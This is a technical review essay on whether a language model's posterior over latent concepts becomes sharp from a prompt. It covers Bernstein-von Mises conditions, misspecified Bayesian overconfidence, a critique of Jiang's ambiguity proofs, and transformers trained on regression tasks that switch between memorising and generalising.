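The theorem can't prove by itself that a posterior concentrates. Kleijn and van der Vaart's general version assumes that the log-likelihood is nearly quadratic close to the centre, and that the posterior already concentrates around that centre at a matching rate. It then derives the posterior's shape. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove concentration separately, from enough prior probability near the centre and statistical tests that can distinguish the centre from every more distant alternative. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) also assumes concentration, but doesn't require a particular rate. Anyone who applies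 the theorem to a language model therefore still has to show that the prompt distinguishes its concept from the others.

### How far a prompt meets the conditions

The first condition, a large number of observations, often fails. Min and colleagues used 16 examples per prompt, and a plain instruction contains none. A short prompt can still produce a narrow posterior, because one sentence may carry far more information than a coin toss. But with few observations, the Gaussian shape and the 1/√n rule are less dependable. Even for a coin, which has only one parameter to estimate, Laplace's method gives a width of 0.145 after 7 heads in 10 tosses, while the exact width is 0.131. Concepts with more continuous features need more data.

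Independence is a better approximation for examples than for tokens. Theories of in-context learning usually assume that the examples are independent once the concept is fixed, and Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, point out that this assumption is often implicit in influential papers. Within an example, each word depends heavily on the words before it, so a prompt of a thousand tokens provides far fewer than a thousand independent pieces of evidence.

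Kleijn and van der Vaart's general version of the theorem covers dependent data if its two premises hold, and *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) gives conditions that also apply to observations that aren't independent. But such premises are hard to verify for natural language. To verify the equivalent premises for separate concepts, Xie and colleagues had to assume hidden Markov models with special delimiter states.

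A posterior with a single peak is easy to guarantee for coins. A function is log-concave if its logarithm curves downwards everywhere. If the prior and the likelihood are both log-concave, so is the posterior, and it can have only one peak. In *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, Brunel (2026) proves versions of the theorem for this case without the usual smoothness conditions.

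To test one consequence of this, Genewein and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs on sequences from coins whose biases were drawn uniformly, which made the prior log-concave. They then searched for prefixes that would adapt the networks to new targets. For a single coin with a bias of 0.2, a tuned prefix of six vectors led to optimal predictions. For an even mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, prefixes of up to 25 vectors failed, because a prefix can move or narrow the posterior's single peak but can't split it in two. Some methods that changed the weights succeeded.

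For language, the posterior over concepts isn't guaranteed to have a single peak. Legal contracts and recipes are probably separate clusters of concepts with little between them, so a prompt that fits both produces two peaks. Laplace's method then needs one Gaussian per peak, and the probability under each is proportional to the peak's height times its width. A peak three times as high as another but only a fifth as wide holds less probability, so the concept at the highest peak may not belong to the most probable cluster.

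A very different concept could also fit the prompt by accident. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), which uses a Laplace approximation in its theory, has to exclude this by assumption. It assumes that the chance that a concept fits as well as the reference concept falls exponentially as the concept's parameters become more extreme.

Flat directions almost certainly exist in language. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is the product of two numbers, a and b. After many tosses with 70% heads, every pair with a product of 0.7 fits equally well. The posterior becomes a thin ridge along these pairs that never shortens, and Laplace's method fails because the curvature along the ridge is zero. Similarly, if a concept includes everything about a text's author, a list of sums in a prompt may identify the arithmetic task but reveal almost nothing about the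 author's nationality. This doesn't make the next sum harder to predict, but the posterior over nationality would still be broad if a later question depended on it.

The last condition is that the true concept is inside the set and has positive prior density, because evidence cannot raise a prior of zero. In one sense, nearly every few-shot prompt fails this condition because of the joins between its examples, which Xie and colleagues treat as a bounded error. The failure is more serious when the task is missing from training altogether.

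Even if all these conditions hold, they describe only the ideal posterior, which a trained network approximates. The same is true of prior-data fitted networks, which are transformers trained on many synthetic datasets to make predictions for a new dataset in a single pass. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) relies on a Bernstein–von Mises theorem for these networks, but exact concentration rates are hard to derive because they depend on the architecture, the training procedure and the synthetic data. The paper therefore tests concentration experimentally on datasets of increasing size.

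Not every prompt narrows the posterior. Genewein and colleagues note that evidence reduces entropy on average but that an unusual sequence can increase it. Suppose a coin is fair with probability 0.99 and has two tails with probability 0.01. The entropy of this prior is 0.08 bits. Seven tails in a row raise the probability of the two-tailed coin to 0.56 and the entropy to 0.99 bits. More tails would lower the entropy again, and a single head would reduce it to zero by ruling out the two-tailed coin.

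### Evidence that counts for less than its nominal amount

If a prompt contains ten examples and then repeats them, it has 20 examples but only the information of ten. A calculation that treats all 20 as independent gives a posterior that is too narrow by a factor of √2. A fractional posterior, also called a tempered posterior, corrects for this by raising the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1:

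p_α(θ | x) ∝ p(θ) · p(x | θ)^α.

At α = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at α = 0 it is the prior. The power multiplies the log-likelihood by α, so n observations count as αn. For the repeated examples, α = ½ gives the right answer. For 35 heads in 50 tosses, α = 0.2 makes the data count as 7 heads in 10. The peak stays at 0.7, but the exact standard deviation rises from 0.063 to 0.131. Telling separate concepts apart also takes more data. Favouring the 0.7 coin over the fair one by 99 to 1 takes about 280 tosses instead of 56.

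A transformer's architecture can make it discount evidence in this way. Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Universal priors*, studied networks that receive a list of counts and estimate the hidden rate behind each one. The networks had no positional encoding, which marks each input's position, and no causal mask, which stops a position from using later inputs. Each output therefore depended only on its own count and the proportion of each count in the whole list, so giving a network the same list twice doesn't change its estimates.

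A network of this kind trained on lists of length n can't use the extra evidence in a longer list of length m. Cannella and colleagues show that the ideal version infers with a fractional posterior, where α = n/m. If the network trained on lists of 512 counts, a list of 2,048 would have α = ¼ and carry the weight of only 512 observations. In their experiments, the outputs of trained transformers were close to those of this fractional posterior. The theory also explains an earlier finding that error stays low on lists longer than those in training but stops falling as the lists get much longer.

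Language models normally have both a causal mask and some information about position, so the explanation doesn't transfer directly to them. It does show that how α changes with prompt length matters. If α stays fixed as a prompt grows, the posterior keeps narrowing, with a width of about 1/√(αnI). If α shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the total evidence is bounded and the posterior stops narrowing. Only measurements can show whether either pattern holds for a given language model.

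### A sharp posterior can be wrong

The derivation of the bell curve does not assume that one of the concepts produced the data, so a posterior can become narrow even when all the concepts are wrong. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up within a limited set of parameter values. That set can contain more than one point, and the posterior need not settle into a stable distribution over it.

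Suppose a unique value is least wrong, meaning that it has the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved that, under conditions similar to those of the standard theorem, the posterior still gathers around that value and approaches a Gaussian with a width proportional to 1/√n. However, the width no longer measures the real uncertainty. In their example, the model fixes the standard deviation of the measurements at 1 when the true figure is different. If the true figure is 3, a range that holds 95% of the posterior contains the true mean only about 49% of the time.

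These results assume a fixed number of parameters. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, studied simple regression models that assumed constant noise when the noise in the data varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to worse and worse models with ever more parameters.

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, give the clearest demonstration that confidence can be arbitrary. A fair coin produces the data, but the only models on offer have biases of 0.4 and 0.6, with equal priors. The two are equally wrong. If there are x heads in n tosses, the odds in favour of the 0.6 model are

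(0.6/0.4)^(2x − n).

The exponent is the number of heads minus the number of tails. A lead of 12 for either side gives one model more than 99% of the posterior. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the lead is typically about 100, and a lead of 100 gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to one. Yang and Zhu calculated that the posterior probability of a given model lies between 0.01 and 0.99 in only 8.8% of datasets of this size. In the other 91%, one of the two wrong models has more than 99% of the posterior, and which one it is depends on chance. With a million tosses, the 8.8% falls to 0.9%.

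In this case, concentration makes the predictions worse. If the posterior had stayed evenly split, the average prediction would have been 0.5, which is exactly right. Once the posterior concentrates, the prediction is close to 0.4 or 0.6.

If one model were less wrong than the other, more data would correct the result, but the correction can be slow. With biases of 0.42 and 0.6, the posterior eventually concentrates on the first model, but after 1,000 tosses the second still has more than 99% of the posterior in 14.8% of datasets. Such strong support for the worse model is too frequent at every sample size from 36 to 11,611, occurring in more than 1% of datasets. Yang and Zhu describe the method as "overconfident before it becomes reliable". The problem doesn't arise when both models err in the same direction, as with biases of 0.4 and 0.42.

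Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why Bayesian studies of evolution so often report near-certainty about how species are related. An early analysis of five great ape species gave one family tree a probability of 0.9999 from 739 sites in their genetic sequences. In one simulation, Yang and Zhu generated sequences from a known tree and analysed them with an oversimplified model of how DNA changes. With 10,000 sites, a wrong tree received a probability above 99% in 16.6% of datasets.

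One remedy is to include the true model among the options. Suppose we add the fair coin to the other two models, with equal priors, and heads lead by 100 after 10,000 tosses. The data then favour the fair coin over the 0.6 model by a factor of nearly 10⁸⁰. Allowing every bias between 0 and 1 also works, and gives a posterior centred around 0.505 with a width of 0.005. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, says the difficulty is reconciling the discrete and continuous approaches, since discrete models can be embedded in a continuous space and continuous models can be divided into discrete ones. A comment below it recommends bagged posteriors, which average the posteriors from many resampled versions of the data. Resampling does make the two-coin result less extreme. Yang and Zhu found that a related measure, the share of resampled datasets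 that favour a given model, spreads evenly between 0 and 1 instead of clustering near 0 and 1.

These remedies are hard to apply to a language model, because nobody can list its concepts and a user's request may not match any of them. If two learned tasks fit such a request about equally badly, an ideal Bayesian model could become confident in one of them because of incidental details in the request's wording. When Xie and colleagues tested their networks on concepts absent from training, the networks that failed could have been uncertain or confidently wrong.

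### A different posterior, over the network's weights

Machine learning researchers also use Laplace approximations to estimate uncertainty about a network's weights. Here θ is the weights and the data are the training examples. *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on common-sense reasoning tasks by adjusting only small added matrices with about 6 million weights in total. It treats the trained values of these weights as the peak, estimates the curvature around them and averages the model's predictions over the resulting Gaussian. This brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) applies the same approach to models that combine images and text.

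The posterior over concepts treats the prompt as data and the weights as fixed. It can be broad when the posterior over weights is narrow, or narrow when that posterior is broad. A deployed model has one set of weights, but a vague prompt can leave many tasks plausible. A small fine-tuning dataset may leave the best weights uncertain, even if the model would interpret a given prompt as a request for translation under every plausible setting of them. A successful Laplace approximation over weights is therefore no evidence that a model settles on one concept.

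## The argument that clear language leaves little doubt about intent

Many prompts are just a short request, without a series of examples. Jiang argues that a single message can be enough to produce a sharp posterior, because people write to be understood, and a successful message lets its reader work out what the writer meant. If most training text is clear in this way, a model that has learned its statistics will usually have little doubt about the intention behind a prompt.

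### Ambiguity as a number

Jiang divides text into messages, such as sentences or statements in a computer program, and treats the writer's intention as the latent concept behind each one. The theory assumes only a complete, countable set of distinct intentions and, unlike that of Xie and colleagues, doesn't need a hidden Markov model.

A language is unambiguous if every message x identifies its writer's intention, θ₀, with certainty:

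p(θ₀ | x) = 1.

Jiang's example is computer languages. Many programs can perform the same computation, but any given program performs only one, even if it has bugs. Natural languages are looser, so for them the condition becomes

p(θ₀ | x) ≥ 1 − ε(x).

Here ε(x) is the ambiguity of the message, and a language whose messages meet this condition is ε-ambiguous. Writers can reduce ambiguity by adding detail or choosing better words. Jiang argues that ε(x) must be small for every meaningful message, because a message that readers often misunderstand is of little use.

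Taken literally, this claim rules out all ambiguity. If two intentions can produce the same message, their posterior probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one of them has a probability of 0.5 or less. When a writer with that intention sends the message, its ambiguity is at least 0.5. A language in which every message has an ambiguity below 0.5 is therefore unambiguous. The claim makes more sense as a statement about most messages.

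The argument from communication also applies only to the intended reader. "See you at the usual place" is clear to a friend who knows the place, but not to a stranger. A language model is often in the stranger's position, because documents usually leave out some of what their first readers knew.

### From a clear message to a predictable reply

The gap between a model's output and one concept's prediction is at most 1 − w for any concept, not only the most probable one. If the concept is the writer's actual intention, 1 − w is at most ε(x), so a perfectly trained model's probability for any reply differs from the probability under that intention by at most ε(x). Jiang's proof replaces ε/(1 − ε) with ε, which is a poor approximation when ε is large, but the result follows from the 1 − w bound for every ε.

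This bound compares replies given the prompt's intention, but a request and its answer are separate messages and usually have different intentions. For this case, Jiang derives a second formula. The distribution of replies is, to within ε(x),

Σ q(θ | θₓ) · q(y | θ), summed over all intentions θ,

where θₓ is the intention behind the prompt and q(θ | θₓ) is the probability that a message with intention θ follows it. The reply can therefore come from a broad mixture even when the prompt is perfectly clear. "What is the capital of France?" has an obvious meaning, but in training documents either an answer or another quiz question may come next. Knowing what the user meant doesn't settle what the model will do.

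Jiang uses the same transition probabilities to explain why intermediate reasoning steps help. Training text rarely goes directly from a hard question to its conclusion, but each small step between them may be common.

To test the theory, Jiang made synthetic languages with six intentions arranged in a circle. Each message is 20 letters long. After each message, the writer keeps the same intention or moves to the next one, with equal probability. In the unambiguous language, each intention has three letters of its own. In the two ambiguous versions (ε = 0.06 and ε = 0.11), messages sometimes include letters that belong to other intentions.

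Jiang trained a GPT-style network with about 21 million parameters on these languages. Given part of a message, the network made predictions close to the correct ones under the true intention, and the gap between the two grew slightly with ambiguity. When the prompt contained several messages with the same intention, the gap stayed small in the unambiguous language. It was larger in the ambiguous languages but shrank as Jiang added messages.

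These results support the step from clear messages to accurate predictions. They can't show that natural language is clear, because Jiang designed the unambiguous language so that a single letter reveals the intention. The design also illustrates the limit on replies, since even a reader who is certain of the current intention has one full bit of uncertainty about the next.

### Do ambiguities multiply?

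According to Jiang's first proposition, if a writer independently produces two messages with the same intention, their combined ambiguity falls to the product of their individual ambiguities, ε₁ε₂. Bayes' rule gives a different answer, which depends on the prior.

Suppose that there are only two possible intentions, and write o for the odds against the true one, so that an ambiguity of 0.1 corresponds to odds of 1/9. If o₀ is the odds before either message, and o₁ and o₂ are the odds after each message alone, the odds after both are

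o₁ · o₂ / o₀.

The table applies this formula to pairs of messages, where each message alone leaves an ambiguity of 0.1. The proposition gives 0.01 in every row.

| Prior on the true intention | Effect of each message | Ambiguity after both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Favours the true intention 9 to 1 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | None | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | Favours the true intention 81 to 1 | 0.0014 |
| 0.99 | Favours the other intention 11 to 1 | 0.55 |

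With equal priors, the proposition is nearly right. In the second row, the messages are uninformative and all the confidence comes from the prior, so a second message adds nothing. In the last row, each message is evidence against the true intention. After either message alone, the true intention still has a probability of 90%, but after both it is less likely than the alternative.

The error is in the proof in Appendix A. For each intention, the proof should use the joint probability of that intention and both messages. It instead multiplies two joint probabilities, one for each message. Both include the prior, so the prior is counted twice, which turns 0.1 into 0.01 in the second row. The proof also treats the messages as independent overall, but messages that share an intention are generally independent only given that intention.

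The second row is consistent with every stated assumption. The messages are independent given a common intention, and each leaves an ambiguity of 0.1, as the proposition requires. The appendix considers only cases in which the two messages have the same intention. If a writer had drawn an intention separately for each message and the two matched, the match would make the more common intention more likely, and the ambiguity would be 0.012. But the writer of a prompt about a single task draws only one intention, so the prior should be counted once.

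Assuming equal priors would repair most of the result. The odds against the true intention after both messages would then be at most o₁o₂, however many intentions there were. Jiang's synthetic languages nearly meet this condition, because all six intentions are equally common in the long run. The simulations therefore could not have exposed the problem.

The same double counting affects Jiang's result on in-context learning, which multiplies the ambiguities of the instruction, the examples and the new input to bound the error. With ten examples and an ambiguity of 0.1 for every part, the bound is 10⁻¹². But if all the parts were uninformative and the prior were 0.9, the true ambiguity would still be 0.1.

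### Where later work assumes a sharp posterior

Jiao and colleagues noticed this weakness. They write that Jiang's results imply that examples always reduce ambiguity, which often contradicts experience, and they attribute this to Jiang's neglect of unequal priors. Their own theory starts from the "dominated inferred task", the task with the highest posterior probability. With a hundred possible tasks, the top one could have a posterior of little more than 1%, so the definition doesn't assume that the posterior is concentrated.

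They then derive a bound on the ambiguity that remains after m examples:

A · (c · a · e^(2nφ))^m.

The symbol A is the ambiguity of the query alone, and a combines this with the ambiguity of the least clear example. The ratio of the highest prior to the lowest is at most c. The last factor allows text before a delimiter to change the log-probability of a token after it by up to φ, in documents of up to n tokens. Examples help only if the expression in brackets is below 1. In the case with a prior of 0.9 and uninformative messages, c is 9 and a is 0.123, so the expression is at least 1.11 and the bound correctly does not guarantee any improvement.

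The conditions for improvement are strict. If the most common task is a million times as common as the rarest, each example must leave odds of less than one in a million against the right task. In documents of 1,000 tokens, the last factor stays below 10 only if earlier examples change the probability of any later token by no more than about 0.1%. The theorem also assumes that the right task is already the most probable one after each example alone, so it explains only how fairly sharp posteriors become sharper.

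Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, assume that the posterior over concepts is sharp. They define a concept as an attribute of a text, such as tense, sentiment or topic, and a full description of a text as a value for every attribute. Their main theorem states that a model's internal representation of a text is approximately a linear mixture of log posteriors, the logarithms of the probabilities of each attribute's values given the text. One of its conditions is that the conditional entropy of the full description, given the text, is close to zero, which means that the text must leave almost no doubt about any attribute. Liu and colleagues present this as a relaxation of a standard assumption in their field, that the text determines the attributes exactly.

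Another condition of the proof is that, as the entropy approaches zero, the tokens it compares must all imply nearly the same beliefs about the attributes. This is hard to reconcile with prediction, because in this theory a context affects the next token only through the attributes, so it would hardly help to predict which of those tokens comes next. Liu and colleagues nevertheless report that their method of extracting concepts has advantages over sparse autoencoders, a common tool for the same job, in tests on the Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. These results support the method, but they aren't evidence that the entropy is near zero, as the proof assumes.

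*I Predict Therefore I Am* reports a closely related theorem that doesn't require each text to correspond to a single set of concepts. Under this theorem, representations approximate the log posteriors of latent concepts, up to an invertible linear transformation. This doesn't establish how sharp the posteriors are, since a network can represent even odds as easily as odds of 99 to 1. A linear transformation can also change the apparent sharpness. For example, doubling a log-odds value turns odds of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1. To read a posterior's sharpness from a representation, researchers would therefore need to fix the scale, for instance by requiring that the probabilities of a concept's values add up to 1.

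### Prompts that do not reveal the task

Where Jiang assumes that messages are informative, Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, calculate the cost when they aren't. They consider K equally likely tasks that are different enough that no single prediction suits any two of them. For any pair, the average KL divergence from the two ideal predictions is at least δ. If the information about the task that reaches the model is at most B nats, the average error is at least

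αδ · [1 − (B + log 2) / log K],

where α is the probability that the user's task is among the K, and the floor is zero if the bracket is negative. The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how often anyone can identify the right option from limited information.

With 1,000 tasks and 3 nats of information, the bracket is 0.47. More training data or a larger model can't lower this floor. The posterior also can't be sharp on average, because its average entropy is at least log 1,000 − 3, or 3.9 nats, the entropy of about 50 equally likely tasks.

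In one of their examples, a patient's pain can take any value from 0 to 1, but the patient reports it as a whole number from 1 to 10. Each number covers a range 0.1 wide. The best guess is the middle of the range, and the remaining variance is 0.1²/12. If the ideal prediction has a standard deviation of σ, the average divergence from it is 1/(2400σ²), or about 0.04 nats for a σ of 0.1. The posterior is narrow compared with the whole scale, but the prediction still has some error.

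The theorem doesn't refute Jiang, because its conclusion holds only if B is low. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could in principle convey up to 216 nats, far more than a user needs to pick out one task in a thousand. Whether B is low depends on how much users actually convey, which Mguni and colleagues didn't measure. They suggest interaction and feedback as ways to convey more.

In *Prompting the Unknown*, Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of information in the prompt experimentally. Their theory splits the uncertainty of a response into four parts, which come from missing information in the prompt, the model's imperfections, real randomness in the task, and different ways of saying the same thing. If the model is perfect and the prompt fully describes the concept, the part from missing information is zero.

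They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and removed growing shares of the text. They sampled 100 answers for each version. As they removed more text, accuracy fell for every model and the entropy of the answers rose. Gemma 2 27B with the full text did better than GPT-4o-mini with 80% of it or less.

The experiment shows that informative prompts make answers more consistent. It is weaker evidence about intention, because the task was always to choose an answer. The shortened questions mostly left out information about the patient, not about what the user wanted.

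### How finely to divide concepts

Zhang, Verma and colleagues also give the example of a request for an email scheduling a meeting, with a time and a room. The task is clear, but the tone may not be. They count different phrasings of the same content as harmless redundancy, but note that style could itself be an implicit concept. If it is, the same variation would count as uncertainty about the concept.

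Suppose that a prompt makes an email 99% likely and leaves formal and casual tones equally likely, whatever the task. Suppose also that the finished text has 40 bits of entropy in total. If the text always reveals its concept, this total splits into two parts:

entropy of the text = entropy of the concept + entropy of the text within the concept,

where every term is conditional on the prompt. The table shows four ways to divide the same invented distribution.

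| What counts as a concept | Weight of the top concept, w | Entropy of the concept (bits) | Entropy within the concept (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| The task | 0.99 | 0.08 | 39.92 |
| The task and the tone | 0.495 | 1.08 | 38.92 |
| Each finished text | Probability of the likeliest text | 40 | 0 |

The model's output is the same in every row. If one concept covers everything, the posterior is always perfectly sharp, but saying that the model has settled on that concept tells us nothing new, because the concept's predictions are just the model's own. The posterior is as broad as the model's output distribution if each finished text counts as its own concept. Saying that a model has settled on one concept therefore means little until the writer specifies how texts are divided into concepts.

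Jiang describes the set of intentions as complete but its contents as unknown, so the theory doesn't specify how finely to divide intentions. The argument from communication favours a fairly coarse division, because it covers only what writers try to convey. Someone who asks for an email and has no view about its tone can be perfectly clear and still leave the tone open.

Dividing by attribute, as Liu and colleagues do, raises a further difficulty because a text can leave little doubt about each attribute but considerable doubt about the full description. If 100 attributes are independent and the most probable value of each has a probability of 0.99, the most probable full description has a probability of only 0.37.

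Adding tasks to the set can increase ambiguity, although Jiao and colleagues state that it can only reduce it, since a larger set offers more candidates for the top task. Their proof keeps the posterior probabilities of the original tasks fixed when new ones are added, but the probabilities must still add up to 1. If "email" is the only task, ambiguity is zero, and it becomes positive as soon as "letter" is added with any weight.

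A claim of sharpness is testable only if researchers choose the set of concepts before they see the results and can tell what each concept predicts. The claim also needs a range of prompts, a position in the text and a threshold, such as a w of at least 0.95 after the prompt for 90% of users' requests. Researchers could then sample many replies to each request and sort them by task. If each concept predicts only one kind of reply, requests that regularly led to several different tasks would count against the claim.

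Defenders of the concentration claim can reply that how to divide up the concepts depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether a model will refuse a request only needs to distinguish concepts that differ in how often they lead to refusal, so uncertainty about tone doesn't matter. Defenders can also merge concepts with nearly identical predictions, which answers the objection that near-duplicates make w artificially low. Merging doesn't help with formal and casual emails, because their wording differs a great deal.

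A further reply is that a good concept should explain why separate parts of a text go together. Suppose a model writes five emails in one response, each either formal or casual. If tone is a latent concept that stays fixed throughout, all five will have the same tone. If each email's tone is chosen independently, with both tones equally likely, all five will match only one time in sixteen. Consistent tone would therefore be a reason to count formal and casual as separate concepts, and the posterior before the first email would then be broad. But this test still allows more than one way to divide the concepts, since a single concept could include the rule "keep the tone of the first email" and predict the same texts.

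## Transformers trained on a known set of tasks

Nobody can list the concepts that a large language model has learned, or calculate what its posterior should be without such a list. Researchers can calculate the correct posterior for a small transformer if they generate its training data themselves. They draw a task from a known distribution, generate a sequence of examples from it, and repeat this millions of times. They train the transformer to predict each item in a sequence from the items before it, and compare its predictions with those of exact Bayesian inference.

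The argument from the training loss is well founded here because the sequences are generated in the two steps that the theory assumes. Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that training requires only samples from the prior, so the prior can be too complex for conventional Bayesian calculation. The drawback is that the trained network outputs predictions but not the posterior over tasks. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, in *In-Context Learning and Bayesian Inference*, trained transformers on mixtures of several families of linear and non-linear functions. Where they could calculate the Bayesian prediction, they found evidence that large enough networks mimic it.

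### Memorising and generalising priors

Much of this work uses linear regression. A task is a list of eight coefficients, w. Each example pairs a random input x, also a list of eight numbers, with an output y = w·x + noise. Researchers draw M tasks from a bell curve over coefficient lists, then reuse those M tasks throughout training. M is the task diversity of the training data.

The memorising prior gives each of the M training tasks a probability of 1/M and everything else a probability of zero. It leads to the clearest case of a posterior over things drawn from the training data. If E is the sum of a task's squared errors on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise, the task's posterior weight is proportional to

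exp(−E / 2σ²).

The best prediction uses the average of the M tasks under these weights.

The generalising prior is the whole bell curve, including tasks that never occurred in training. With this prior, the best prediction comes from ridge regression, which is least squares with a pull towards zero:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X holds the inputs seen so far and y their outputs.

The two priors lead to posteriors of different shapes. Under the memorising prior, the right task starts with a weight of 1/M. To match the combined weight of the other tasks, it needs about ln M nats of evidence against each of them, which is 2.1 nats for 8 tasks and 10.4 for 32,768. The tasks also lie closer together as M grows. On average, one example provides |w − w′|²/2σ² nats of evidence for the true task w over another task w′. With σ² = 0.25, each example provides about 15 nats against the nearest alternative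 to a typical task when there are 8 tasks, but only about 1.6 when there are 32,768. Even so, 16 examples would normally be enough to put nearly all the memorising posterior on one task.

The generalising posterior never concentrates on a single task. After four examples, the coefficients are still exactly as uncertain as under the prior in four of the eight directions in which they can vary. After 16 examples, each coefficient still has a standard deviation of just under 0.2, compared with 1 at the start. The same prompt can therefore produce a posterior concentrated on one task or spread over a range of tasks, depending on which prior the network has learned.

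### The task-diversity threshold

The memorising prior gives the lowest possible training loss, because it matches the training data exactly. A perfectly trained network should therefore always use it. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós et al.) tested this with an eight-layer transformer and prompts of up to 16 examples. The paper compared the transformer's predictions with those of both ideal predictors, on training tasks and new ones.

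With up to about 64 training tasks, the network closely matched the memorising predictor, doing very well on familiar tasks and poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the memorising predictor. This shift left its training loss above the minimum.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the change was gradual simply because the network had not seen each task often enough. If so, more sequences per task should always move the network towards memorising. They increased the number of sequences, first with larger batches and then with longer training, and the network moved towards memorising only below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above it, more training on the same tasks brought the network closer to ridge regression. A smaller, four-layer network had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and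 training it four times as long did not shift the threshold.

Imprecise memory of the tasks alone doesn't account for the result. Raventós and colleagues built a predictor that blurs each point of the memorising prior into a small bell curve, as imprecise memory would, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this predictor.

In further experiments, the threshold only doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from 8 to 16 and then 32, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of coefficients. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, and extra capacity raised it in the small network. Because the threshold depends on the network and its training, it is hard to guess which side of such a threshold a language model would be on. Raventós and colleagues also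 note that it isn't clear how to count the tasks in a collection of text.

They call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because a Bayesian predictor with the training tasks as its prior would not produce it, although one with the generalising prior would. Even with tens of thousands of training tasks, 16 examples in the prompt were enough to give a sharp posterior over those tasks. Predicting from that posterior would have lowered the loss, but the network's predictions matched those from a broader posterior.

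### Transient generalisation

A network can also change from one predictor to the other during training. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on between 1 and 32,768 regression tasks, and also on an unlimited supply. At the end of training, networks trained on up to 128 tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, and those trained on 362 or more behaved like ridge regression. Networks trained on 182 and 256 tasks were in between.

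These figures are far below the 16,384 of Raventós and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Carroll and colleagues report what a network had learned by the end of training, while Raventós and colleagues looked for the point at which more data no longer moved a network towards memorising. The studies also used different architectures and noise levels.

When networks were trained on between 16 and 128 tasks, their error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as they specialised in their training tasks, a pattern called transient generalisation. Networks trained on only a few tasks memorised them without generalising first, while networks trained on more tasks than the threshold learned ridge regression directly and kept using it.

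Carroll and colleagues explain this by a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They borrow a result about Bayesian inference over a network's weights, in which the evidence against a solution after n training samples is approximately

n × loss + λ × log n.

The number λ measures complexity and works like a count of effective parameters. The first term grows faster than the second as samples are added, so a simple but less accurate solution can be preferred only while there are few samples. Suppose that memorising has a loss 0.01 nats lower per sample than ridge regression but a λ 50 higher. Ridge regression is then preferred until about 54,500 samples, and memorising is preferred after that.

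The measurements partly support this. The estimated complexity of the memorising networks rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of ridge regression at about the diversity where transience began. But it stopped rising above 32 tasks, which the researchers did not expect. Transformers also learn by gradient descent, so the formula is only an analogy for their training. It implies that they should always move from ridge regression to memorising eventually, but above the threshold they did not. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether this was due to limited capacity, insufficient training, a loss of flexibility during training, or a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference.

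### Predicting which strategy a network learns

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the trade-off into a formula that gives numerical predictions. They studied linear regression, a classification task, and urns, where the network sees a series of draws and has to predict the next ball. They model a transformer's output as a weighted average of the memorising and generalising predictors. The log-odds of the memorising one are

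γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β).

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much memorising lowers the loss. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated by compressing the code and data each one needs. A memorising predictor has to store every task, so K_M grows with task diversity. The only free parameters are α, β and γ.

They fitted these three numbers to some of the training checkpoints and used the formula to predict the rest. Over 72 grids of training length and task diversity, the predictions explained an average of 97% of the variance in the transformers' outputs for regression. The mean rank correlation was 0.97 for urns, and the mean agreement was 0.92 for classification.

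The formula also predicts that memorising takes over at a time proportional to (complexity gap / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)). If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio would quadruple the time. As predicted, the observed times grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks, although the last two points departed from the prediction. As the number of tasks grows and the two predictors come closer to agreeing, ΔL approaches zero and the predicted time approaches infinity.

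Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about this threshold. In the urn experiments, even networks trained on very diverse tasks drifted slowly towards memorising, which suggests that the threshold only marks where the drift becomes too slow to notice. Raventós and colleagues found that networks above the threshold kept getting closer to ridge regression throughout training. The disagreement is unresolved because no finite training run can rule out a later reversal, and the two groups used different tasks and training schedules.

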